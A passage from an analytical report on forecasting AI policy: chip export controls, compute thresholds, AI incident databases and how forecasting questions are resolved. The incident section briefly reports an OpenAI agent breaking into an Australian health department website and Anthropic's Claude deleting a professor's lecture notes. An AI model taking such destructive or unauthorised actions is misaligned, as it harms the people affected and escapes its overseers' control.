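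Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) was about foreigners using an API to reach models hosted on American servers. In December 2024 forecasters gave a restriction before 2026 a 22% chance, and the figure later fell to 1.9%. A restriction of roughly this kind came in 2026, when the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* says the government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June 2026 traders gave a 52% chance of another such action before the end of the year. The 1.9% may still have been a good forecast, because it covered only restrictions before 2026, but it would have badly misled anyone who read it as a sign that Washington had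 no interest in such controls.

Some questions exclude actions aimed at a single company. RAND's successor question, which ran to 31 July 2026, required a control not limited to a single country or entity, so an order about one company's models would seem not to count. A Manifold market on a new AI-chip rule by 30 September 2026 did not count the blacklisting of individual companies unless it was part of a wider rule. Such exclusions stop minor news from settling a question, but some of the most important US decisions of 2026 have been about one company or one chip.

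Nvidia's H200 is the clearest case. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would license its sale to China, and China has approved some imports, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, sales under the licence must not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, and total shipments to China must not exceed half of equivalent US shipments. Sellers must also identify the final users and stop unauthorised people from renting the chips remotely.

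The limit of one half seems well suited to a forecasting question because it is a simple ratio. Compliance with the other conditions is much harder to observe. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that buyers in China can redirect chips after import or use shell companies to hide their identity. Successful smuggling also leaves little evidence for resolving a question. Forecasts about whether a rule will be issued can therefore be scored much more reliably than forecasts about whether it will work.

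*Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024) asked about new restrictions before 2025. The 48 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and the question resolved No. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that US controls on selling advanced chips do not clearly reach the same chips when someone rents them over the internet. The American Action Forum describes the controls as already covering cloud services. The IAPS reading seems more likely, since Congress is considering a bill to clarify the authority over remote access, but anyone writing a question about "new" cloud controls needs to specify which reading it assumes.

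Policy can also tighten and loosen at the same time, so nobody could sensibly settle a question on whether US controls had become "tighter" overall. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a strategy that pairs this invitation with a stricter, tiered review of chip sales.

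### Chinese chips and the chip trade

IAPS wanted to know how well China could supply itself with AI chips, because this affects how capable Chinese AI will be and how much incentive there is to smuggle chips. Its researcher Erich Grunewald wrote the questions for Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) tournament. The tournament opened in December 2023, has 27 questions and no prize money, and runs until 2033. One of the launch questions, listed in *Metaculus launches Chinese AI Chips Tournament*, is how much of Nvidia's quarterly revenue in 2024 would come from China. Company accounts can settle that question, but they don't show how many chips are smuggled.

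Manifold's *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips* uses the criteria of a Metaculus question, which resolves Yes if it is credibly reported before 2027 that a Chinese firm has ordered more than 20,000 AI chips designed and made in China. Metaculus forecasters already put the probability at 99% in 2024, so although the question is precise, forecasters would learn almost nothing from a Yes.

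A comparison of output would be more useful. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, or roughly 1% to 2% of the American figure. But the Huawei range is wide enough that a question with a cut-off of 100,000 could resolve either way, depending on whose estimate the resolver used.

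Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* asks whether any frontier model trained by a Chinese firm before 2027 will have used mainly Chinese chips, assuming there is at least one such model. The crowd forecast was 53.8% in 2024. It was presumably near 85% in September 2025, since Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025) asked whether it would be above that level a week later, and forecasters gave that a 44% chance. By 2026 the forecast was at 69%, according to Metaculus. The Chinese developer Zhipu has built a model with Huawei's chips, according to Brookings, so the answer may depend on whether a model like that counts as "frontier".

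CSET's Foretell used forecasts of trade statistics to gauge China's dependence on foreign chips. In December 2020, Saif Khan and Michael Page published four scenarios for how far the American and Chinese chip industries might separate on the Foretell blog. Foretell also ran questions on US exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and on China's total imports of both. The questions covered equipment because if China could not buy it, the country would still need foreign chips and export controls on chips would remain effective.

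For US chip exports to China in 2022, the crowd's last forecast put 71% on the correct range, $8.5 billion to $10 billion (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021)). The crowd did worse on China's total chip imports that year, with a last forecast of 40% on $380 billion to $410 billion and 36% on the correct range, more than $410 billion (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2021)). On the Brier scale from 0 to 2, these forecasts score about 0.12 and 0.61, compared with 0.80 for an even split across the five ranges.

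Both questions stayed open until 1 January 2023, after 2022 had ended, so the final forecasts could draw on trade figures for much of that year. United Nations data provided the official answers in August 2023. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020), on equipment imports in 2021, took longer to resolve. It closed to forecasts in March 2021 and resolved in December 2022.

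The bigger problem is that one customs code covers all kinds of chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. A ban on the few most powerful AI chips could matter a great deal for AI but barely change the total, which is more than $410 billion.

### Training runs and total computing power

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the size of training runs. In 2019, the Metaculus crowd gave a 70% chance that an AI would be trained using about 6 × 10²³ operations by the end of that year (*Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations*), but it didn't happen. In 2022, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast spending on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Their forecast was soon too low, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*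 acknowledged that it was "already inaccurate".

A third case is hard to judge. In Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, the crowd's median for one date was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Metaculus has displayed two results beside that forecast, 13,500 and 321,000. The forecast is close to the first result but far below the second. The question covers several dates, so the results may belong to different years.

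In 2025, RAND asked whether a US organisation would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027, and whether a non-US organisation would. That threshold is one doubling above the compute used to train Grok 4. The question's background cites a 2022 analysis which found that the compute used for leading models doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2026. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd put the chance at 81% for a US organisation and 55% for a non-US one. Shortages of electricity, chips or money were good reasons not to forecast higher. RAND's site has since closed, before the question's deadline, so RAND will probably never score these forecasts there.

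Forecasts of the world's total AI computing capacity have risen quickly. According to Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, the crowd estimated in 2025 that the world would have 64.8 million H100 equivalents on 1 January 2028 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), and by 2026 its estimate for that date was 105 million. Forecasters also expected the largest single owner to hold 22.7% of capacity, which is relevant to concerns about concentrated power.

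Some of the published forecasts seem neglected. On Metaculus, 24 people forecast the difference in training compute between the largest models from authoritarian and non-authoritarian countries at the start of 2030. Their median was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. That could be right only if the two sides' largest models used almost the same amount of training compute.

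### A conditional forecast about limiting compute

Metaculus also paired the question about limiting compute before 2026 with one on when AI systems would be able to develop AI software. The crowd forecast 13 July 2028 if the United States imposed limits and 10 April 2027 if it didn't. The condition resolved No, so Metaculus annulled the first branch, and the 2028 forecast can't be scored. The 2027 forecast still can be, but only as a forecast about a world without limits. The 15-month difference between the two dates therefore can't be tested as an estimate of how much limits would delay this kind of AI.

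Even perfect forecasters could have produced a misleading gap. A conditional forecast compares futures in which the United States limits compute with futures in which it doesn't, and those futures will differ in other ways too. Here is an invented example in which fast and slow progress are equally likely:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives without limits | 2027 | 2033 |
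| AI arrives with limits | 2028 | 2034 |
| Chance that the government imposes limits | 40% | 10% |

Limits delay AI by exactly one year in both columns. But the government is more likely to act when progress is fast, so news of limits raises the chance of fast progress from 50% to 80%, and news of no limits lowers it to 40%. The average arrival dates are:

- with limits: 0.8 × 2028 + 0.2 × 2034 = 2029.2
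- without limits: 0.4 × 2027 + 0.6 × 2033 = 2030.6

The gap between these forecasts is not a reliable measure of what compute limits do. Treating it as one would imply that limits bring AI forward by more than a year. In other cases, the gap could exaggerate how much limits slow AI, because a government cautious enough to limit compute might also slow AI by other means.

Forecasters seem to expect restrictions to go together with other events. Participants at the 2023 workshop gave US compute restrictions by 2025 a 30% chance if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and 10% if it didn't. (A catastrophe counted as moderate if it drew public concern from a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council.) They also put the chance that AI agents would repeatedly improve themselves at 90% without restrictions on AI systems calling their own APIs, and at 67% with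 them. Metaculus inferred that promoting such restrictions could have a high impact for anyone worried about such self-improvement. But this follows only if the futures with and without restrictions would otherwise be much alike.

The forecasts in the compute pair were also weak. Only 12 people contributed. An older median for one of the branches was February 2031, with the middle half of the probability running from January 2027 to March 2040, so a gap of 15 months is small compared with the uncertainty. Because the condition was so unlikely, forecasters also had little reason to think hard about a branch that Metaculus would almost certainly annul.

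The condition was also loose. The background text in Manifold's copy mentions that worries about cryptography or cryptocurrency might lead to legal limits on computing, so a law against cryptocurrency mining might have met the condition without affecting AI developers. Anyone who wants to know the policy's effect has to ask about it directly. One better question would be how much later AI would arrive with limits than without them if a coin toss decided whether to impose them, though no resolver could ever settle it.

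### What a FLOP count misses

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so most published figures are outside estimates. RAND's rules for the 10²⁷ question gave priority to developers' own statements, then to Epoch AI, and then to other experts. An Epoch AI estimate would count even if Epoch had labelled it "Speculative". RAND also promised to void the question if new information showed that a model published before the question opened had already reached 10²⁷. Revising the estimate for Grok 4 to double its value would have been enough to void the question and leave every forecast unscored.

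Even a correct total would be an imperfect measure of what a model can do. It counts low-precision and high-precision operations equally, and it leaves out the computing used to run the model after training. Better algorithms also let developers get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

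The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties, and it lets the European Commission amend the figure. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 50 times that much compute. As training runs grow, more models will exceed a fixed threshold, including some that may pose little risk. A rising count of models above the threshold could therefore mean that dangerous systems are becoming more common, or only that computing has become cheaper.

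LawAI, a legal research institute commenting on a draft of the California report, still thought compute was the best available basis for a threshold because it is clear and measurable. It called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", since a law can otherwise soon stop covering the systems it was written for. Two people made forecasts on Metaculus' *Will the FLOPs thresholds outlined in the US Executive Order* (2024), which asked when the US government would update the thresholds in Biden's order.

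## What has been forecast about AI incidents and their reporting?

Most forecasts about AI incidents predict how many a particular database will list by some date. A few predict when AI will first cause a disaster of a given size. Anyone can look up a database's total, but its entries can range from deaths to newspaper articles about risks that haven't materialised.

### Where the counts come from

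In May 2024, the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* introduced the definitions that its monitor now uses. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
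- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but hasn't.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how software counts AI incidents and hazards. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into one event. A small language model discards AI-related events that don't look like incidents or hazards, and a larger one classifies the rest. The larger model then classifies the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. Another model adds details such as the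 industry and the country, and compares the event with the ten most similar entries to catch duplicates. In one place the OECD puts the output at around 10 incidents or hazards a day, and in another at 30.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,935 entries by November 2026. That month's incidents included job cuts at the airline Qantas and the deletion by Anthropic's Claude of a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. The hazards included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a prediction of job losses in Germany over 15 years. The combined total is therefore closer to a count of worrying news stories about AI than to a measure of harm.

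The AI Incident Database relies more on people, because its editors decide whether to accept each report and which incident it belongs to. By October 2025 it had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next largest named contributor with 93, so fewer new incidents would probably be recorded if Atherton took a year off.

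The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses a language model to sort the database's incidents by cause, type of risk, severity and the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, and adds no incidents of its own. MIT says that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, but warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

Severity is particularly hard to classify. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Eight language models did about as well as the reviewers on most categories, but four did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. Better instructions brought one model up to the human standard, though MIT developed and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents. MIT now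 plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model and new instructions. This could change the number of "severe" incidents on the tracker, and so affect forecasts of that number, even if no new incidents are added.

### The healthcare question

The drug company Roche sponsored a set of AI questions on Good Judgment Open in 2025, in a competition with prizes and badges, according to Good Judgment's *By Invitation Only*. In February 2026 it sponsored another question on the site, *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026). Forecasters predicted how many incidents and hazards in "Healthcare, drugs, and biotechnology" the OECD would report for February to May 2026. The total for those months was 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025.

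The table shows the crowd forecast on the first day, with some simple projections for comparison.

| Total | Crowd forecast | What would give this total |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% | A fall of more than a quarter |
| 75–104 | 7% | No change from 2025 (103) |
| 105–134 | 72.5% | Growth of 2% to 30% |
| 135–164 | 18.5% | The same increase as the year before (147) |
| 165 or more | 2% | The same percentage growth as the year before (180) |

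The crowd thought growth would slow sharply. It gave only a 2% chance to the range the total would fall in if growth continued at the previous year's rate. That may have been sensible, since forecasters could look up more recent months on the OECD's chart. But the crowd was small, possibly just two people. Every range had started the day at 20%, and the new figures are all whole or half percentages, as they would be if two people had forecast in whole numbers. The forecast's score would depend almost entirely on whether the total was between 105 and 134.

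Under the rules, the resolver was to read the total from the OECD's chart once the figures for May were available. But the OECD was relabelling its older entries, so someone who checks the chart later may find a different total from the one shown in June. The question didn't specify what to do if the chart changed. An earlier Roche question from Good Judgment Open (2025), about which company led a ranking of language models, provided for further instructions if the source changed how it presented its data.

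The labels on individual entries are also debatable. The OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), dated 18 May, counts as an incident partly because clinicians spent extra time correcting the software's notes. The OECD's *Potential Risks of AI Chatbots in Medical Patient Management Highlighted* (2026), from June, counts as a hazard although the chatbots treated only simulated patients.

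The industry label can be just as important. When a Bulgarian ombudsman warned about a draft law on automated reviews of disability decisions, the OECD monitor's software filed the warning under healthcare. When an OpenAI agent broke into the website of an Australian health department, the software filed the breach only under government, security and defence. A question about healthcare would therefore include the warning but not the breach.

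### A forecast for 2030

In 2025 a team at a forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database's yearly totals to predict that there could be 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. They used Poisson regression, which suits counts of events and lets the expected total grow by a roughly constant percentage each year. They allowed the growth rate to change in 2021, when the numbers began to climb faster, and gave more weight to recent years. They also adjusted the results to prevent implausible falls, which is part of the reason the forecast shows growth.

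To test the model, the team forecast the totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024, using only data from the years before each. The model predicted 91, 120 and 204 incidents, all too low. The database had 98, 149 and 215, so the average error was 15.7. The team also tested a simple rule that takes the average of the last three years and scales it up by recent growth. The rule's average error was 26.4, but it was closer than the model in both 2022 and 2023. The more complicated model did better overall only because of 2024, when the total jumped and the rule predicted just 160.

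The team reported that all three totals fell within the model's 90% intervals, but they had widened the intervals until all three did, so this isn't an independent test. Even intervals that contain the true answer only 60% of the time would contain all three about 22% of the time. The model's intervals were also wide, averaging about 1.7 times the total.

The headline increase also depends on the baseline year. The interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, which is 6 to 11 times the 2024 total of 215 but only 4 to 8 times the model's own median forecast of 302 for 2025. The median for 2030 is 1,902, or more than five new incidents a day. The database depends so heavily on one editor that it might not be able to record that many even if they happened.

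### More harm, or better records

We can break a count of incidents down like this:

recorded incidents = incidents that occur × share that somebody notices × share that enters the database

The OECD monitor's count of healthcare entries rose by 75%, from 59 in 2024 to 103 in 2025. If the monitor recorded 10% of events in 2024, there were 590 events that year. If it recorded 15% in 2025, there were 687, an increase of only 16%. If it recorded 20%, there were 515, a decrease of 13%.

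These percentages are invented, but there is good reason to suspect the real ones changed. In November 2024, between the two periods, the OECD replaced its older machine-learning software with language models. It has been relabelling the earlier entries for consistency, which should help, but part of the rise from 59 to 103 may still be due to the change of software, which matters to anyone extrapolating from it.

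News coverage of AI has also grown. According to the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends*, the number of reported incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable. The monitor's own page, however, describes the share as falling. AI news doesn't measure AI use, so a year with many product launches would lower the share even if people were no safer.

Duplicates can distort the trend even more. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as separate events. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one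 case was left for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to show much of a trend.

The AI Incident Database has a different weakness, which is that one entry can cover either a single death or a practice that affects thousands of people. It had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. A language model estimated that those twelve covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 harms, almost all of them from two entries. One of the two was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

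Even a complete count of harms wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous to use, because people might just be using it more. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the two effects for chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. From OpenAI's figures and surveys of web traffic, they estimated that Americans had 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. The number of bad responses rose by about two thirds, but their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

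This result depends on large assumptions, especially that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave 59% weight to the conclusion that use is rising while harm per use is falling, 10% to harm per use rising, and 32% to "unclassifiable". These weights seem about right for data this indirect, and they are more useful than a count of 77 entries.

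### What public health can offer

Epidemiologists have long worked with incomplete reports, since many sick people never see a doctor and some reports arrive late. Abraham and colleagues propose treating AI incidents similarly. They correct the counts for late reports, divide them by a measure of how much people use the technology, and adjust for media attention. Then they try to place each kind of incident in one of six phases: no known cases, rare cases, rapid expansion, a steady uncontrolled problem, a steady controlled problem, and a rare controlled problem. Sean McGregor, a co-author who launched the AI Incident Database, presented the work in May 2026 at a workshop run by NIST, the American standards agency. In his slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), he concludes that estimating the current situation this way is possible "but also super hard".

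In the best test so far, Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with collisions reported to California from January 2019 to February 2025. The state requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received reports of up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news reports hardly raised the correlation.

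When the two series were classified separately, their phases also rarely matched, agreeing in 15% of months when chance alone would give about 10%. A forecaster who predicted the database's count perfectly would have known almost nothing about how many collisions California recorded that month.

Abraham and colleagues propose that a panel of experts declare the phase, using the data and their knowledge of the industry. To illustrate this, they read the self-driving reports and pick out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. This is a reasonable account of how the business grew, but it identifies changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was. They had also analysed the state's figures, so it isn't clear that an independent panel would have reached the same conclusions.

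There is no official record of fraud and other harms involving deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) to compare with. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for how much it is used. Their method dates the lasting rise in risk to March 2022, before the raw count surged in 2023. Under their six-phase rules, the problem since then would count as under control, but they labelled it not under control because nothing had been shown to reduce the risk.

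That disagreement would matter a great deal to anyone forecasting the phase. A question such as "Will deepfake fraud still be uncontrolled in 2028?" is closer to what policymakers want to know than a question about the number of database entries, but its resolution criteria would have to specify the panel and the rules.

### A disaster too large to miss

Forecasting questions can also avoid the recording problem by asking about an event large enough to be hard to overlook. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the general public.

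The experts and superforecasters also said when they would expect such an event if it did happen. Both groups gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough idea of the nearer-term risk:

| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 18% | 35% | 70% |

The panel most often expected the disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. With these causes, people may disagree about whether an event was "AI-driven" even if nobody disputes that many people died. For example, a power grid might fail in a heatwave after several mistakes, only one of them made by AI software. The damage figure is also less certain than the death toll, because it depends on which losses are included.

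The forecasts will also be slow to show how accurate the forecasters are. The question could resolve Yes at any time but can't resolve No until 2051, and that would be only one result. The panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked much sooner. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. For 2026, the median expert forecast was $25 billion if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion.

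The FBI's number also misses cases, because some victims don't come forward, and it covers cybercrime with and without AI. Its advantage is that it measures money lost, so one enormous theft can outweigh a thousand small scams, which it couldn't do in a count of incidents.

### What companies must report, and what the public will see

Legal reporting duties might seem to solve the problem, since companies would have to report incidents whether or not a journalist noticed. But most of the new rules won't produce a public count. Mengesha and colleagues summarise them as they stood in May 2026:

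| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | No duty to combine the reports or share them publicly |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | No public disclosure requirement |
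| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |

In the EU, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, so no single office automatically has the total. There may be few reports about high-risk systems until the postponed requirements start to apply in December 2027. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. They found no other jurisdiction with a duty to report AI incidents.

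More reporting duties may be coming. According to the OECD monitor, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded to the breach of the health department website by announcing an AI safety regulator that would require rapid incident reports and impose penalties.

For now, these laws are more useful for forecasting what governments will do than how many incidents will occur. Forecasters could predict whether the EU's AI Office will publish an incident total by the end of 2027, or whether Australia will pass a reporting law by then and how many hours it will give companies to report. A regulator's announcement could settle either question.

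California's self-driving rules already make it possible to forecast collisions per million miles, which is a better measure. The state collects data on both collisions and miles driven, companies face penalties for failing to report, and a bigger fleet wouldn't automatically raise the rate. An equivalent for chatbots would need companies to disclose how many conversations take place and how many go wrong. None of the three laws in the table requires companies to publish this information.

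If a regulator starts publishing totals, the first few years' figures will be difficult to forecast because there will be no past figures to extrapolate from. They will also be easy to misread, because the total will probably rise as companies learn what they have to report.

### When an incident comes to light

The dates in the OECD monitor follow the news, so they can be months or years later than the events. The breach in Australia happened in June 2026, but the entry about it was written when Albanese announced the regulator and is dated 10 November. An entry dated 9 November describes four cases of South Korean pupils cheating with AI-enabled glasses, which happened in 2023 according to its summary.

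This affects the healthcare question, which is about how many incidents "will occur" between February and May but takes its answer from the monthly totals on the chart. If a hospital's AI system harmed patients in April and the news came out in July, the harm would fall within the question's period but be missing from the total when the resolver checked. A 2025 accident that newspapers reported in March could be included.

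The date of disclosure can reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose someone had asked whether an AI agent would break into a government website before 1 July 2026. The correct answer is Yes, because of the Australian breach. But if the breach was not yet public on 1 July, a resolver who had to decide that day would have said No, and a forecaster who had given a 90% chance of a break-in would have scored very badly even though one had happened. If the question had instead been whether a breach would be *reported* by 1 July, No could have been the correct answer, but people would have been forecasting how quickly companies and governments disclose their failures.

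Waiting before adjudicating a question helps, but how long to wait depends on the type of incident. In the AI Incident Database, the median reporting delay for deepfake incidents since 2021 is one day, according to Abraham and colleagues. For self-driving cars, the average delay is 170 days. Adjudicating after a month would catch most of the deepfakes but could miss many of the car accidents. It would probably also miss failures inside AI companies, where people who know about an incident may have reasons to keep quiet.

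## Who decides what happened, and what if events do not fit the question?

In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median expert also gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

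The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later, the US government issued a directive suspending foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, according to Kalshi, which ran a market on the return of Fable 5. But the institute ruled that the directive didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Credit for a near miss

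A forecaster who foresaw the directive should probably get no credit on this question. Panellists who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a system, not whether a company may publish it. The directive fits that argument quite well, so counting it as a restriction on release would have penalised people for paying attention to the wording.

A score on this question doesn't separate that forecaster from someone who expected the government to do nothing. The invented example here has one question about restricting a model's initial release in 2026 and another about restricting access to any model, including those already on sale. It assumes that the June directive is the only restriction that year. The scores are Brier scores, so lower is better.

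| What the forecaster expects | Initial release | Score | Any access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government action | 10% | 0.02 | 10% | 1.62 |
| Action after release | 10% | 0.02 | 80% | 0.08 |
| Action before release | 80% | 1.28 | 90% | 0.02 |

It takes both questions to identify the forecaster who understood what was coming. On the narrow question, the forecaster who foresaw the directive only ties with the one who expected nothing to happen. On the broad question, the best score goes to a forecaster who was wrong about how the government would act.

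Companies could also keep the LEAP question open by being cautious. Some panellists took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and expected governments to act soon. Others thought such restraint would replace government action. If companies withhold their most dangerous models, even a willing government has no release to restrict.

### One law, several questions

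The blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) and Metaculus run a forecasting contest with questions suggested by the blog's readers. *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) offers $10,000 in prizes, based on the forecasts that stood on 17 January. One of the questions is Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which had a crowd forecast of 21% from 820 people in July 2026. A copy of the criteria appears in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, where traders gave it 26% in May. To resolve Yes, the question needs:

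- a federal law or executive order, enacted after 31 December 2025 and before 1 January 2027
- at least one new AI safety requirement on a private entity that develops or deploys AI models
- a requirement intended to prevent material harm from an AI system's general capabilities or potential for misuse, such as compulsory risk assessments, safety evaluations, incident reporting, deployment limits or access controls
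- a requirement that applies because of the model's general capability level, or because it is a general-purpose model, and not because of a specific application, audience or type of content

Requirements about privacy, copyright or federal procurement don't count.

The June 2026 executive order was an early test of this wording. In May, an automated trader on Manifold switched from No to Yes because the White House was studying a system for vetting models before release, which the trader predicted would qualify. But the final order kept testing voluntary and gave the government 30 days for it, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order does provide for some binding cybersecurity directives, but National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes them as covering the federal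 government.

Metaculus listed the "watered down" order as a reason for a lower forecast and left the question open, which seems right under the criteria. But Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* interprets the order as an attempt to use voluntary participation to get a result similar to that of compulsory approval. If all the leading companies take part, the order could have much the same effect as one that would have resolved the question Yes.

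The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is an easier case. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies had agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord almost certainly fails the test, because it is neither a law nor an executive order and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", but a resolver would have to read "requirement" very loosely to count that. Even if the government later made the accord a condition of federal contracts, the question would probably still resolve No because of the exclusion for procurement.

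A Polymarket question on nearly the same subject has quite different rules, which are reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* The president must sign a bill that forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems, limits how developers train them, bars them from certain uses, or requires human oversight. The price was 9% on 3 June. The table shows how each question would probably resolve after some real and imagined events. Only the LEAP answer on the June directive is an official ruling.

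| Event | LEAP | ACX/Metaculus | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No | Probably not (neither a law nor an executive order) | No |
| June 2026 order on voluntary testing | No | Probably not | No |
| September 2026 accord | No | No | No |
| Executive order requiring safety tests for the most capable models | Only if it restricts a release | Yes | No |
| Law requiring developers of those models to report incidents | No | Yes | Probably not |
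| Law barring AI companions for children | Probably not | No | Probably |
| EU blocks a new model on safety grounds | Yes | No | No |

The two crowds were forecasting different events, neither of which includes the other, so the gap between 9% and 26% doesn't show that they disagreed about Washington.

Resolution criteria can also exclude most of what a government is likely to do. A Manifold market on regulation of "Mythos-class" models resolves Yes only if a new statute or final agency rule makes licensing or vetting of those models compulsory. One trader put the chance at 15% to 18% when the price was about 35%, because the criteria excluded the most likely forms of action. We could learn very little from a No resolution about whether the government had responded to such models.

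### Staff and authors as judges

The RAND Forecasting Initiative let forecasters request clarification of a question, but its published rules gave them no way to appeal an answer. The staff had no bet on the outcome, but they chose and wrote the questions to serve RAND's researchers and policymakers, so they may have wanted the answers to look useful.

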